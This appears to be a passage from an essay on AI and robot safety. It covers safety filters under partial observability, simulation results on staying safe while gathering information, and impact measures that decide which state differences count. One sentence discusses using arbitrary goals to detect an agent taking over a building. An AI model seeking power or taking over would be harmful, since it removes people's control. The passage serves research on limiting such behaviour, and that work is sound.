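The first network received images of the block but discarded the information about it. Its filter stayed within the 2% limit overall but accepted 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe. A restoration check could likewise have a low average error rate and still miss much of one kind of damage. The third network kept the information about the block. With its filter, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, but 6% of runs ended in contact with a wall, compared with at most 1% for the other two filters. Retraining would not have helped if the camera images had not shown the block. These results come from a single simulated environment.

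A filter can be less cautious if it accounts for future information. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) notes that conventional filters treat a robot's uncertainty about others as fixed, even though the robot could learn more by interacting with them. For restoration, this suggests allowing a next step that is safe with or without hidden damage, if the step will also help reveal the damage.

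Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, show how much it matters that a robot actively looks for information. Their robot had to reach a goal and avoid a forbidden area while knowing only its approximate distance from an antenna. They ran 100 simulations of each version.

| Version | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the goal | 37% | 53% | 33% |
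| With a safety filter | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 41% | 97% | 40% |
| With both | 98% | 95% | 95% |

With the filter alone, the robot usually stayed safe but got stuck because it never found out where it was. A restoration criterion that can only return "not proven" would leave systems idle too, so it should come with a procedure for ordering another test. But gathering information can be dangerous. In another simulation, the best place to take measurements was right beside the forbidden area, and a robot that sought information without a filter stayed safe in only 3% of runs.

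The guarantee that Vahs and colleagues prove also weakens over time, because it applies separately to each interval between measurements. If each interval is safe with probability at least 99%, the guarantee for 50 intervals is about 61%. A 95% guarantee for all 50 would require about 99.9% per interval.

### Which differences to ignore

To use any of these methods, someone must first decide which differences count. They cannot all count, because even a robot that puts a cup back exactly where it was has warmed the room and moved the air. If ~ required every air molecule to return to its old place, the probability of restoration would be practically zero whatever the tests showed, and the criterion would forbid everything.

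Krakovna has argued that deciding which differences between states matter is the most serious problem for measures of an agent's impact. If a measure treats all differences alike, it will be dominated by things people don't care about, such as heat and air currents. One answer is to make the agent's view of the world coarser, so that states which differ only in their air molecules look identical to it, as they do to people. But people can't perceive everything that matters to them. A criterion limited to human senses would count a room as restored even if it now contained a poisonous gas that nobody could see or smell.

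Choosing an intermediate resolution doesn't solve this, because poisonous gas is also a matter of which molecules are in the air. It differs from a harmless draught in its effect on people. Krakovna concluded that it may be impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and independent of human values.

She also pointed out that in a chaotic world every action is irreversible, including doing nothing. Her proposal is to preserve options instead of states. Suppose one of the goals on a list is to have vases in the room. Breaking a vase makes that goal harder to achieve in any future, however the other details turn out. In the criterion above, s ~ s₀ could then mean that

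Vᵢ(s) ≥ Vᵢ(s₀) − εᵢ for every goal i on the list,

where Vᵢ is how well people can achieve goal i from a given state and εᵢ is a loss small enough to ignore. The positions of air molecules drop out because no goal on the list depends on them. Poisonous gas counts if one of the goals is to spend an hour in the room without getting ill.

Writing the list requires knowing what people value, which impact measures were partly meant to make unnecessary. Krakovna thought randomly chosen goals wouldn't work, because most of them would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner, whose attainable utility measure was under discussion, disagreed. He expected even arbitrary goals to reflect large changes in an agent's power, since power helps with almost any goal. Using such goals might be enough to detect an agent taking over a building. But a robot doesn't breathe, so it loses no power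 when gas fills a room. The list therefore has to include things that people want to be able to do.

Krakovna accepted that the choice depends on values but didn't think this ruled out the approach. She argued that the test is whether choosing the list is easier than teaching an AI system everything people care about. It might be enough to list a broad sample of those things and rely on the agent to generalise from them. She also mentioned a method that infers people's preferences from how they have left the world. An intact vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have been careful to walk around it. The method would probably learn less about breathable air, because people rarely have to work to keep air breathable.

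Another way to find out what counts is to ask the people and institutions that a plan may affect. The eCFR rules require this of an owner who wants to close a nuclear site but keep restrictions on its use. The owner must bring together a broad cross-section of the community to discuss the plan, and publish a summary of where they agree and disagree.
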